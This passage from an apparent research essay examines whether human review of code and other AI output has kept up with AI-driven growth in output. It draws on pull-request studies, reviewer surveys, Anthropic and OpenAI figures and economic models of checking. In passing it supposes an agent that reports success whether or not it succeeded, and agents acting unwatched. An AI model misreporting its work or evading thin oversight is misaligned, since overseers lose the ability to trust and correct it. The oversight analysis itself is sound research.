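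Growth in the workforce explains much of the increase in human review. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.1 times, from 21 to 44. Total output grew 3.1 times, so the number of active developers must have grown about 1.5 times, as the number of reviewers did. The company therefore had no more reviewers per developer than before, although the average developer was producing twice as much code.

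As the amount to review per reviewer doubled, the median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. This pattern would appear if reviewers chose to spend a fixed amount of time on careful review, but also if they had no more time to spend, whatever they preferred.

Developers worked only slightly more overall. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Any large increase in review time per person would therefore have had to come mostly from time previously spent on other work, such as writing code.

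### How the company kept up

At first, some changes took longer. He and colleagues measured the time from a developer's first saved work on a change until the pull request merged or closed. Before output rose sharply, the slowest tenth of the changes that got a written comment took more than about 63 hours. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

For all merged changes together, the same threshold peaked at about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026. It fell because fewer changes went through careful review, which was still slower than before. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human review, not by reviewing faster.

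AI reviewers took over part of the job. They read a change and write comments much as a colleague would, and within months of the new goal they covered more pull requests at this company than people did. Late in the study, the company also began automatically approving some changes based on AI review.

By April 2026, AI tools had reviewed 84% of pull requests and people had reviewed 68%. AI review therefore supplemented human review on at least 52% of pull requests and replaced it on at least 16%.

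No law required a person to review each change, so the company could decide that some no longer needed a human reviewer. This lets it keep producing code without people spending more time on review.

### Comments in open-source AI projects

One company may be unusual, especially one that set a public target for output. Bodkin and colleagues collected data from 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI software in public. They compared the first three months of 2024, before AI agents were writing much of the code, with October 2025 to June 2026.

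Among 337 regular contributors, the amount of code submitted rose by a median of 183%, from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, but the true share must be higher because many tools leave no trace.

In early 2024, reviewers wrote 3.96 comments on specific lines per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.44 on changes with signs of AI use (36% of the earlier rate) and 1.82 on other changes (46%). Bodkin and colleagues, who propose audits of whether developers understand their own work, see the drop as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

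Multiplying the growth in code by the fall in the comment rate gives a rough idea of the total amount of commentary per contributor:

- at the rate for AI-written changes, 2.83 × 0.36 = 1.02;
- at the rate for other changes, 2.83 × 0.46 = 1.30.

The amount of code nearly tripled, while the total commentary on it grew by between 2% and 30%, an elasticity of 0.02 to 0.25.

This calculation combines figures that cover different sets of code changes. The growth figure is for the median regular contributor and includes unmerged changes, while the comment rate covers all contributors but only merged changes that a person reviewed. The comment rate also counts lines in automatically generated files, which reviewers have little reason to discuss.

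Reviewers wrote about 54,000 comments on 13.6 million lines of code in the first quarter of 2024, and about 108,000 comments on 59.2 million lines in the second quarter of 2026. These figures are sums of monthly totals, which avoids combining different groups, and they exclude the accounts that submit the most pull requests, which are discussed below. Comments doubled while reviewed code grew by a factor of 4.4, an elasticity of 0.47.

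However, this total includes many new projects, which bring their own reviewers. The number of repositories with at least five pull requests in the quarter rose from 465 to 1,152. Total checking rose partly because more people were doing it, as at the company in He and colleagues' study, so the elasticity for a fixed group of people would probably be lower than 0.47.

The result also depends on how output is measured. The number of pull requests each person reviewed rose 2.5 times, and their average length rose from about 370 lines to 630. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by only 22%, from 1.45 to 1.14. Measured against the number of reviewed pull requests, the elasticity of commenting is 0.74, which is much closer to 1, the value at which commenting would keep pace with output.

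Human review declined most for the busiest accounts. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They call these accounts "fleet operators" and associate them with automated submission. The fleet operators' share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. People reviewed about half of the fleet operators' changes in early 2024 and 22% in the second quarter of 2026.

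### The same reviewers over seven months

Averages for a company or a set of projects can change because the reviewers change. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by following 400 individuals, who wrote 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025.

Each person's reviews were put in order and divided into ten equal groups. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first group and 42.4% in the last. Requests for revisions fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Line comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the average number of words in them fell from 18.6 to 13.5. Meanwhile, the median wait for a review more than tripled.

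The increase in approvals looks smaller when each person's reviews are split into halves, with 30.1% approved in the first half and 36.8% in the second. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

One explanation is habituation, in which people stop looking closely after many acceptable changes. Another is justified trust, in which people approve more because the code has improved or they have learned which changes are safe. Yu and colleagues favour habituation but do not rule out trust.

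They found that the median size of AI-written pull requests had not fallen, so reviewers were not simply getting smaller changes. Among reviewers who handled both AI-written and human-written changes, approval of AI-written changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. This comparison doesn't help distinguish habituation from trust, because approvals of AI-written changes would also rise if AI agents were improving and human authors were not.

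The fall in comments is weaker evidence for habituation than it seems. People whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were inspecting the code less. But better code would also lead to fewer comments and more approvals.

Timing is a better way to distinguish the effect of improvements in an AI agent from habituation. An improvement reaches all the agent's users at about the same time, so its effect on approvals should depend on the date. Habituation depends on how many reviews a person has done. When Yu and colleagues included both the date and the person's experience in a statistical model, approvals varied with experience and had little relation to the date.

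That does favour habituation, although each reviewer's experience increases with the date, so the two are hard to separate. Experience could also lead to better code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that people who take part in reviewing AI-written pull requests are often steering the agent rather than evaluating the code separately. Someone who has done this many times may have learned to give clearer instructions, and so may get fewer bad changes.

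Researchers could get a firmer answer by planting known errors in the queue and checking whether experienced reviewers miss more of them. AI agents have also improved a lot since July 2025, so an approval rate that was too high then might be reasonable now.

Yu and colleagues do not report how many pull requests each person had waiting, so a review elasticity cannot be calculated from their data. The data do suggest that people can come to check each item less closely over a few months, even when the items stay the same size. An estimate that assumes people spend a constant time on each kind of review, like the one for the company He and colleagues studied, could therefore be too high.

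### Signs that checking has held up

Other findings are more reassuring. In Bodkin and colleagues' data, people reviewed 77% to 78% of merged changes in early 2024. In June 2026, they reviewed 79% of changes without detected AI use and 71% of changes with it. With the busiest accounts left out, the share that people reviewed rose from about 78% to 81% in the 332 repositories that were active throughout.

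The gap between AI-written and other changes disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so a few projects with very many AI-written changes seem to account for it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also averages within each project, to keep the biggest ones from dominating. It reports that people review a smaller share of AI agents' changes than of human-written ones, but that the share has risen for agents' changes and stayed stable for human-written ones.

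Many open-source projects kept asking for a human review while their output grew, so the fall from 89% to 68% at He and colleagues' company is not a general rule. Since comments did not keep up with the code, these projects seem to have spread human review over more code, whereas the company also stopped requiring it for some changes.

Coverage can also be much lower than in either case. Duma and colleagues found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large public collection received no review at all, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) manually examined 364 merged pull requests from the same collection that had at least one human comment. They found no sign in 79.1% of these that a reviewer had requested or made a revision. Reviewers had clearly influenced the code in only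 15.4%.

The results varied widely by AI tool. Reviewers had asked for or made revisions in 29 of 49 merged changes from GitHub's Copilot, but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Some of this difference may come from checks that authors did before opening the pull request, which review records don't show.

Reviewers also do not seem to check AI-written code less carefully than other code. He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from the first human review until they merged or closed. Rahman and colleagues report that an analysis of 278,790 review conversations found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code, but He and colleagues found no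 difference in the number of rounds at their company.

This is good evidence that reviewers were not more lenient with AI-written code. But a comparison within the same month cannot detect a decline in review that affects all changes equally. The share of pull requests with a written comment could fall by almost half over a year while AI-written changes still got slightly more comments than others at any given time.

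Reversals did not become a larger share of pull requests at He and colleagues' company. Developers who had merged an AI-written change were more likely to open a bug fix in the next week, but also more likely, by about the same amount, to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular.

However, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Some of these fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody had had time for, and others may have repaired faults in the new AI-written code. He and colleagues could not tell them apart because they had no access to the company's list of reported problems. Even if the share of faulty changes had stayed the same, there would be about three times as many of them.

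### Whether AI reviewers save human time

Quality could hold up with less human time per change if AI reviewers do some of the work well. The largest study of their effect, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects. It divided each project's history into three periods: first, no generative AI took part in reviews; next, language models commented on the changes; and finally, AI agents could also look through the rest of the project and run tools to test their findings.

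Zhong and colleagues measured speed as the number of days from opening a pull request to the final decision, divided by the thousands of lines it changed. The effect depended on how a project had introduced AI reviewers:

| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per thousand lines, before AI reviewers | Same, with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | 6.0 |
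| Quickly, starting with language models | 22% | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Quickly, once agents were available | 32% | 10.4 | 5.9 |

The improvements in the first and last groups are statistically significant. But these figures include waiting time, so they don't measure how long people spent reading. Dividing by the number of lines also makes the review of a longer change look faster if the decision takes the same number of days. In these two groups, reviews with AI agents were more likely to involve large changes, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up.

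Faster decisions did not come with better review quality. Zhong and colleagues judged quality by six warning signs, or "review smells", including a change of more than 500 lines, a description that lacks context and a decision that takes more than two days. During the two periods with AI reviewers, 78% to 94% of pull requests with AI involvement had at least one of the six signs, compared with 69% to 76% of those that only people reviewed.

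Most of that difference comes from one warning sign, which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those with AI agents. Any project that has one AI tool review everything will show this sign, however good the tool is. None of the six signs measures how many errors reviewers missed, so the study provides only weak evidence of worse checking and no evidence of better checking.

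In most reviews that an AI agent started or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. This probably saves human time, but the person may be relying on the agent's judgement, as radiologists did when they accepted a wrong suggestion about a mammogram.

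When a language model joined a review that a person had started, people wrote a median of four comments, compared with two in human-only reviews. People may have had to settle points from the model's comments, or they may have turned to the model for more difficult changes.

AI review can also increase the amount of work that arrives. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which became publicly available in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, before and after they adopted the tool, using maintainers who had not yet adopted it as a control group. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, or roughly a quarter more comments in total.

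Quick feedback may have encouraged people to submit more, just as faster roads led people to travel farther. Pull requests from human accounts rose sharply in the first month but later fell below the control group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising. When Copilot reviewed pull requests from automated accounts, they merged more slowly than changes without its review. Human-submitted pull requests that it reviewed merged slightly faster.

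The tool may not have caused the whole increase, since maintainers chose when to start using it, and some may have started because they expected more work. The comment count may also include the AI reviewer's own comments, which maintainers still have to read, though reading them may take less time than finding the same problems themselves. The study therefore shows that maintainers had more to deal with, but not how many more hours they worked. Newman and colleagues also found that developers who used AI for review more often did not report less difficulty with the volume of changes, though their interviews suggest that a heavy load may lead people to use it.

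## What reviewers and AI companies report

Code review records seldom show how long reviewers spend checking, but researchers can ask them in a survey. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at one company in July and August 2026, after interviewing 24 others there, most of whom had heavy review loads. Of the survey's respondents, 82% had used AI to help with their own reviews, and only 1% had no experience of AI review.

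### Weekly hours before and after AI

The median respondent's six to ten hours a week looks high next to figures from before AI coding tools. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reported that Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, with a median of 2.6. *Process Aspects and Social Dynamics of Contemporary Code Review* (Bosu et al., 2017) surveyed developers at Microsoft and in open-source projects, and estimated that review took 10% to 15% of their time, or four to six hours of a 40-hour week.

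Comparing the middle of each range would suggest that review time has grown by a factor of 1.6 to 3, but the samples differ. Newman and colleagues' survey left out people who rarely review, and only 9% of those invited gave usable answers, so heavy reviewers may be overrepresented. Google's figure doesn't depend on people's memory as a survey does. A gap of this size also existed before AI. In a 2013 survey by Bosu and Carver, open-source developers reported reviewing for an average of 6.4 hours a week, twice the Google average.

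Developers' answers about how they had adapted are better evidence that review hours have risen. 34% said they were setting aside more time for review, and they rated this among the most helpful things they had tried. If they increased their review hours by half and everyone else's hours stayed the same, total review time would rise by 17%. If output also doubled, the review elasticity would be about 0.23. This is only an illustration, because the survey did not measure how many hours people had added, but a modest increase by a minority would raise total review time by much less than a large rise in output.

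### Less thorough reviews

Newman and colleagues also asked developers who had worked before AI-assisted coding what had changed since:

| Experience | More often, or harder | Less often, or easier |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
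| Authors who could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Review getting in the way of other work | 32% | 21% |

The third row shows a large shift, while the last row shows a small one that is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The reverse would be expected if reviewers had mainly responded by working longer on reviews. They seem to have handled the growth more by checking less thoroughly than by giving up other work. However, the answers give only the direction of each change, not its size.

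Reviewers gave up some thoroughness deliberately. Of the respondents, 57% had become more selective about what they looked at within a change, and 41% decided up front whether to review a change in depth, wait for the author or skip it. 71% said their reviews had moved towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. A reviewer who leaves formatting and simple mistakes to software can spend less time on a change and still catch the most important problems.

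But 56% also found review more mentally draining than before, and 53% had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee had been asked to stay in full control of the code but at some point lost the patience to read it line by line.

Of the people who used AI for review, 78% said it improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it made them faster. Yet they had slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who did not use it, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. One interviewee wrote a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

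Of the respondents, 54% found at least half the time that AI review had missed important issues, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on it.

In the survey, 47% of developers said that descriptions lacking necessary context had become less common, and 20% said more common. Developers also saw the same kinds of mistakes repeated somewhat less often. But 40% saw subtly incorrect code more often, while 26% saw it less often. Subtle errors take longer to find than missing context, so better-presented changes do not necessarily need less checking.

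Newman and colleagues mostly chose interviewees for their heavy review loads, and these reviewers were more negative than the survey respondents. They complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who passed comments straight to an AI agent. One said that reviewers used to go easier on authors with a good record, but now every change needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. If reviewers could no longer rely on an author's record, each change would take longer to review while the number of changes is also growing.

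### Checking AI output outside software

Evidence from other kinds of office work is thinner. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, by Tate and Yang, draws on a panel discussion with people from industry in New Zealand. Tate and Yang write that the person who drafted a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but that with generative AI the reviewer does more than 80%.

That reversal can happen without any increase in checking. If a report used to take eight hours to write and two hours to review, review was 20% of the work. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour and the review still takes two hours, review becomes 80% of the work. The reviewer's workload grows only if more reports arrive or each one needs more correction. Tate and Yang think both are happening. People now use AI to write reports on subjects they know little about, and a 50-page draft that took less than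 half an hour to produce can take an expert hours to correct. Some reviewers cope by letting drafts through, though a panel discussion cannot show how common this is.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. They did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise, which suggests they put more effort into harder cases. Two of the three authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the third is a paid contractor there.

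A follow-up message is also a poor measure of checking. A scientist has no reason to send one after reading an answer closely and finding nothing wrong, or after copying the answer without reading it. Laboratory tests of an AI answer don't appear in the chat either.

### Forty-five times as much code

AI companies probably face this problem most acutely, because they use their own best models and often have them before anyone else. Anthropic published figures on its code in its stock market listing documents. According to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September 2026. In the third quarter, code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

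If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code by volume, each engineer would still be writing 4.5 times as much code without Claude as in 2024. That seems unlikely, so either Claude's share is well above 90% or the company counts contributions rather than the amount of code in them.

Neither figure covers review time, but the ratio of 45 limits what review can look like. Suppose that in 2024 each engineer contributed 100 lines a day and spent 10% of an eight-hour day reviewing colleagues' code. The table shows the time available for each line after a 45-fold increase:

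| Review time per engineer per day | Seconds per line | Scrutiny per line, relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: 48 minutes for 100 lines | 29 | 100% |
| 2026: still 48 minutes, for 4,500 lines | 0.6 | 2% |
| 2026: 2.5 hours (an elasticity of 0.3) | 2 | 7% |
| 2026: the whole eight-hour day | 6.4 | 22% |

To keep spending 29 seconds on each line, every engineer would have to review for 36 hours a day. Hiring more engineers would help only if they reviewed code without producing any, because the figure is already per engineer.

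A tenfold increase in review time would fill an engineer's day, so the elasticity of review time over this period could not have been above 0.6, however careful the reviewers were. If review had started at 15% of the day, the limit would be 0.5.

Review of the important code may have fallen by less than the table suggests. When code is easy to produce, people tend to write more tests and one-off analyses and tools, much of which may never have needed line-by-line review. Engineers may also have spent more or less than 10% of their time reviewing in 2024. But even if nine-tenths of the new code needed no human review, the rest would still be 4.5 times the old volume.

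Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Under the definition quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer is supervising whether they answer in a few seconds or spend an hour examining the repair.

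### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI measures the work of AI agents in its research organisation. In its first report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI found that by mid-August agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

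By October, the median had risen to $2,400 a day and agents' running time had risen to 5.7 workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's summary of the company's November report. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their average daily peak.

Those 5.7 workdays amount to nearly 46 hours of agent work a day. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking it would have 2.6 minutes for each hour of agent work. Checking all day would allow only about ten minutes. Running time is only a rough guide to how much there is to check, because an agent can run for a long time and produce little, for example while it waits for an experiment to finish. Spending is no better a guide, because it may rise when researchers use more expensive models. Still, the median researcher's spending quadrupled in about two months, while working days got no longer.

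Agents need less help than they used to. From March to October, the share of delegated tasks they completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

A higher success rate reduces the human work per task but not necessarily the total. Of 100 two-to-four-hour tasks, 77 would have failed or needed help in March, compared with 54 at October's rate. If researchers increased the number of such tasks they delegated by more than 43%, more tasks would fail or need help than in March. If an agent reports success whether or not it succeeded, researchers must also check every task to find the failures, even though 46% needed no help.

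Agents' success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. Monitoring a training run is a form of checking, so agents are taking over some of the checking too.

OpenAI's September report contains a small piece of evidence about how researchers use the time they save. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments, but fewer people were coming because agents could solve their problems. One team stopped holding the sessions and spent the time improving its systems rather than checking agents' work.

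In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A team that made this trade would have 40% fewer people to check the agents' output. Some interviewees complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop".

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. Checking continued after publication, and the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Many of the results came with formal proofs. A computer can check these, which spares people the most laborious part of the checking, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

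### Staff who no longer read the code

Some people at these companies have stopped reading most of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven work. He added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon wrote that staff had to have a second copy of the Astra model read the first one's output. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing.

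Bodkin and colleagues chose these individual remarks to support their case for audits, so the remarks cannot show how many engineers still read code. But they are consistent with the growth in output, since nobody can read 45 times as much code as in 2024 with the same care.

Anthropic's own account is less definite. The company has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has described the steps by which companies adopt AI and placed Anthropic on the third, moving towards the fourth. At the third step, automatic reviews guard against mistakes and people look only when something seems wrong. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run, and AI starts most of them.

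Managing by exception saves a lot of time at first. Suppose the ten-person team from earlier examples has software that picks out 10% of changes for a person to read. With 300 changes a week, the team would spend 24 minutes on each of 30 changes, or 12 hours. But if the software keeps picking out 10%, review time grows in proportion to output. At 1,000 changes a week, the team is back to 40 hours. To keep review time from rising further, the software would have to pick out a smaller share, which is safe only if the changes have become safer or the software has become better at choosing.

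Other organisations disagree about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues cite an instruction from the software company StrongDM that people must not review its code. Guidelines from the large open-source project Debian and the software security organisation OWASP require human review of every change.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic has also studied how people outside the company supervise Claude Code. The agent normally needs the user's permission before certain actions, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can instead let it act without approval and interrupt it if they see something going wrong.

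*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which Anthropic published in February, compared users with different amounts of experience. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work the agent does after one message from the user.)

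Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users tend to check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed. Someone who approves actions one at a time sees each command with little context, and because most commands are harmless, approval can become automatic after a few hundred. Watching the overall direction of the work may take less time and catch more of the mistakes that matter, such as an agent solving the wrong problem.

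The interruptions have other possible explanations. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small and notes that experienced users may set more ambitious tasks. Harder tasks go wrong more often, so interruptions could rise even if people paid less attention. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session, leaving mostly those who trust it.

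More interruptions per turn need not mean more interruptions per hour of work, because turns can also get longer. Among the longest turns, the time Claude Code worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A user who interrupted 5% of 25-minute turns would interrupt once every 500 minutes of agent work, and so would a user who interrupted 9% of 45-minute turns. This example illustrates only a possibility, since typical turns are much shorter and the doubling took place over time rather than as users gained experience.

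Interrupting also works only if someone is watching. A permission request stops the agent until even a distracted user responds, whereas an agent that approves its own actions carries on. A person running one agent can follow what it does, but a researcher running four can follow one closely or glance at each in turn, and may not notice that an agent is deleting a file until the file is gone.

OpenAI's researchers also step in often, intervening at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the six months to July. But Bodkin and colleagues note that an intervention rate does not distinguish people who understand the code from people who react to its results. A researcher who steps in whenever a test fails may intervene many times a day and still miss every error that the tests don't catch.

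## Economic models of who will do the checking

Code output per engineer at Anthropic has grown about 45-fold since 2024. If producing work becomes nearly free, output could grow thousands of times, and past elasticities may not predict well what people would do. Economists' models of how firms and workers might respond differ mainly over how much time people could spend on checking and who would pay them to do it.

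### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from two costs. In the simplest version of their model, the cost of having AI do a task is:

c_A = i / K

Here i measures how hard a task is to automate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is computing power combined with the knowledge AI can draw on. When K doubles, every task costs half as much to automate. A firm gives a task to AI once automating it costs less than w, the wage it would pay a person.

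The cost of having a person check the result is:

c_H = w × t / S

Here t is the time before a mistake becomes apparent, and S is the checker's experience. Some programming errors show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment can take years to go wrong. Catalini and colleagues count all of t as a cost, even if reading the proposal takes an hour, because the checker is responsible for the outcome throughout. Experienced checkers can often tell sooner whether something will fail, so their checks cost less at a given wage.

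A firm also has a checking budget, B, which is the most it would pay to check a given task. Comparing the two costs with w and B gives four possibilities:

| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs more than B |
|---|---|---|
| AI costs less than a person | AI does the work and people check it | AI does the work and nobody checks it |
| AI costs more than a person | People do the work, and others can afford to check it | People do the work, and nobody can afford to check it |

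More computing power increases the number of tasks AI can do cheaply, but not the number people can afford to check. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task. AI can do 20 of them cheaply, and people can afford to check 60, so people may be able to check everything AI does. If AI later does 90 kinds cheaply and people can still afford to check only 60, at least 30 kinds of AI work go unchecked.

Checking may become more expensive. In the model, people gain experience by working or practising, and lose a fixed share of it each year. If half of the practical work shifts to AI and nobody adds training, experience eventually falls by half, and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues cite a finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 16% relative to other workers.

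Keeping reviewers skilled could take up much of the time AI saves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a model in which people learn only from cases that they work through themselves and that the AI gets wrong. They lose skill when they leave cases to the AI. Suppose they gain ten times as much skill from each case they learn from as they lose from each case they leave to the AI. If the AI fails 10% of the time, they must work through half of all cases to maintain their skill. If it fails 1% of the time, they must work through 91%. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to work through more than nine cases in ten, which would leave little time saved.

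### Why firms would use unchecked work

Suppose 1% of a firm's items contain a mistake that does $10,000 of damage, and checking an item costs $40 and catches 80% of these mistakes. Each check prevents $80 of damage on average, so it is worth doing. But if three-quarters of the damage falls on other people, the check saves the firm only $20, and the firm does better by skipping it.

Competition makes this worse. If customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they won't pay extra for checking, and firms that check will lose business to cheaper rivals. Firms that check also aren't paid when others benefit from the tools and knowledge they develop.

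Hiring better experts may not solve the problem. Someone with twice the experience might check in half the time but charge three times as much per hour, so the check would cost 50% more. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to check samples and to concentrate experts where mistakes do serious harm, as in healthcare, finance and defence. As AI labour keeps growing, the share of its work that people check falls towards zero. The review elasticity e would then be well below 1 and approach 0 as people run out of hours.

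This prediction depends on the assumption that more computing power does not give people more capacity to check. Human hours are limited, and experience takes years to build. Catalini and colleagues agree that having AI check AI would be cheap, but argue that the checker would miss many of the same mistakes because the two systems would share blind spots. They assume the size of this effect and do not measure it. If AI checkers made largely independent mistakes, human time would limit checking much less.

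Human checking is also scarce in the model partly by definition. Once a machine can do a check reliably, as with an automatic software test, that check counts as production, so only the checks that require people still count as checking.

Catalini and colleagues think three things could expand checking. Better monitoring tools would make mistakes visible sooner, realistic simulations would give people more practice, and liability would make firms willing to pay more for checking. However, monitoring tools don't necessarily increase review time.

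The model would look wrong if people kept checking the same share of AI output, just as thoroughly, while that output doubled several more times. Anthropic's figures fit the prediction, but they only weakly support the rest of the model, because the limit on people's hours is enough to keep the elasticity of checking time with respect to output well below 1.

### When checking is most of the job

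A more optimistic argument is that automating everything else frees people to check. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans explains when this might happen. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents has more time for strategy, which is valuable if strategy determines whether the client wins. Cheaper and better legal services may also attract more clients.

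The underlying idea comes from Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of production, in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. When machines do most tasks well, the product's value depends more on the tasks people still do. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) quotes a paper by Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income for this reason. If checking is the remaining task, pay and working time should shift to it.

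Take a developer who reviews for four hours of a 40-hour week and spends the other 36 writing code, planning and attending meetings. AI then takes over 28 of those 36 hours, and the developer spends them on review. Review has gone from 10% of the job to 80%, but review time has grown only eightfold, from four hours to 32. The table shows what happens if output keeps growing after that:

| Growth in output | Growth in review time | Review elasticity (e) | Scrutiny per item, relative to before |
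|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 8 times | 1 | 100% |
| 45 times | 8 times | 0.55 | 18% |
| 100 times | 8 times | 0.45 | 8% |
| 1,000 times | 8 times | 0.30 | 0.8% |

The model that Catalini and colleagues use to warn about unchecked work contains the same mechanism. It combines human judgement, which includes directing and checking AI, with work that either people or AI can do:

effective labour = (S × J)^(1 − α) × (P + A)^α

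J is the time people spend on judgement, P is the time they spend on other work, and A is the amount of AI work that people can verify. The constant α sets how much the other work matters. If α is 0.9 and there is no AI, people get the most done by spending 10% of their time on judgement. When A reaches seven times the total human working time, the best share rises to 80%. Judgement time and the total amount of other work, human and AI, have then both grown eightfold. They keep growing in proportion until people spend all their time on judgement.

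The optimistic and pessimistic arguments can both be right at different times. While people still have other work to give up, checking time would grow roughly in proportion to output (an elasticity of about 1). Once they don't, it would stop growing (an elasticity of 0) unless firms hire more people.

Higher pay for checkers would not by itself mean more checking. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) consider a future in which people permanently do some tasks and machines do the rest. The human tasks become so valuable that workers eventually receive nearly all income, even if no one works longer. A company could spend a growing share of its budget on reviewers and still have less review time for each item.

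The argument also fails if machines take over checking. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) points out that standard economic models imply that workers' share of income falls towards zero once automation is advanced enough.

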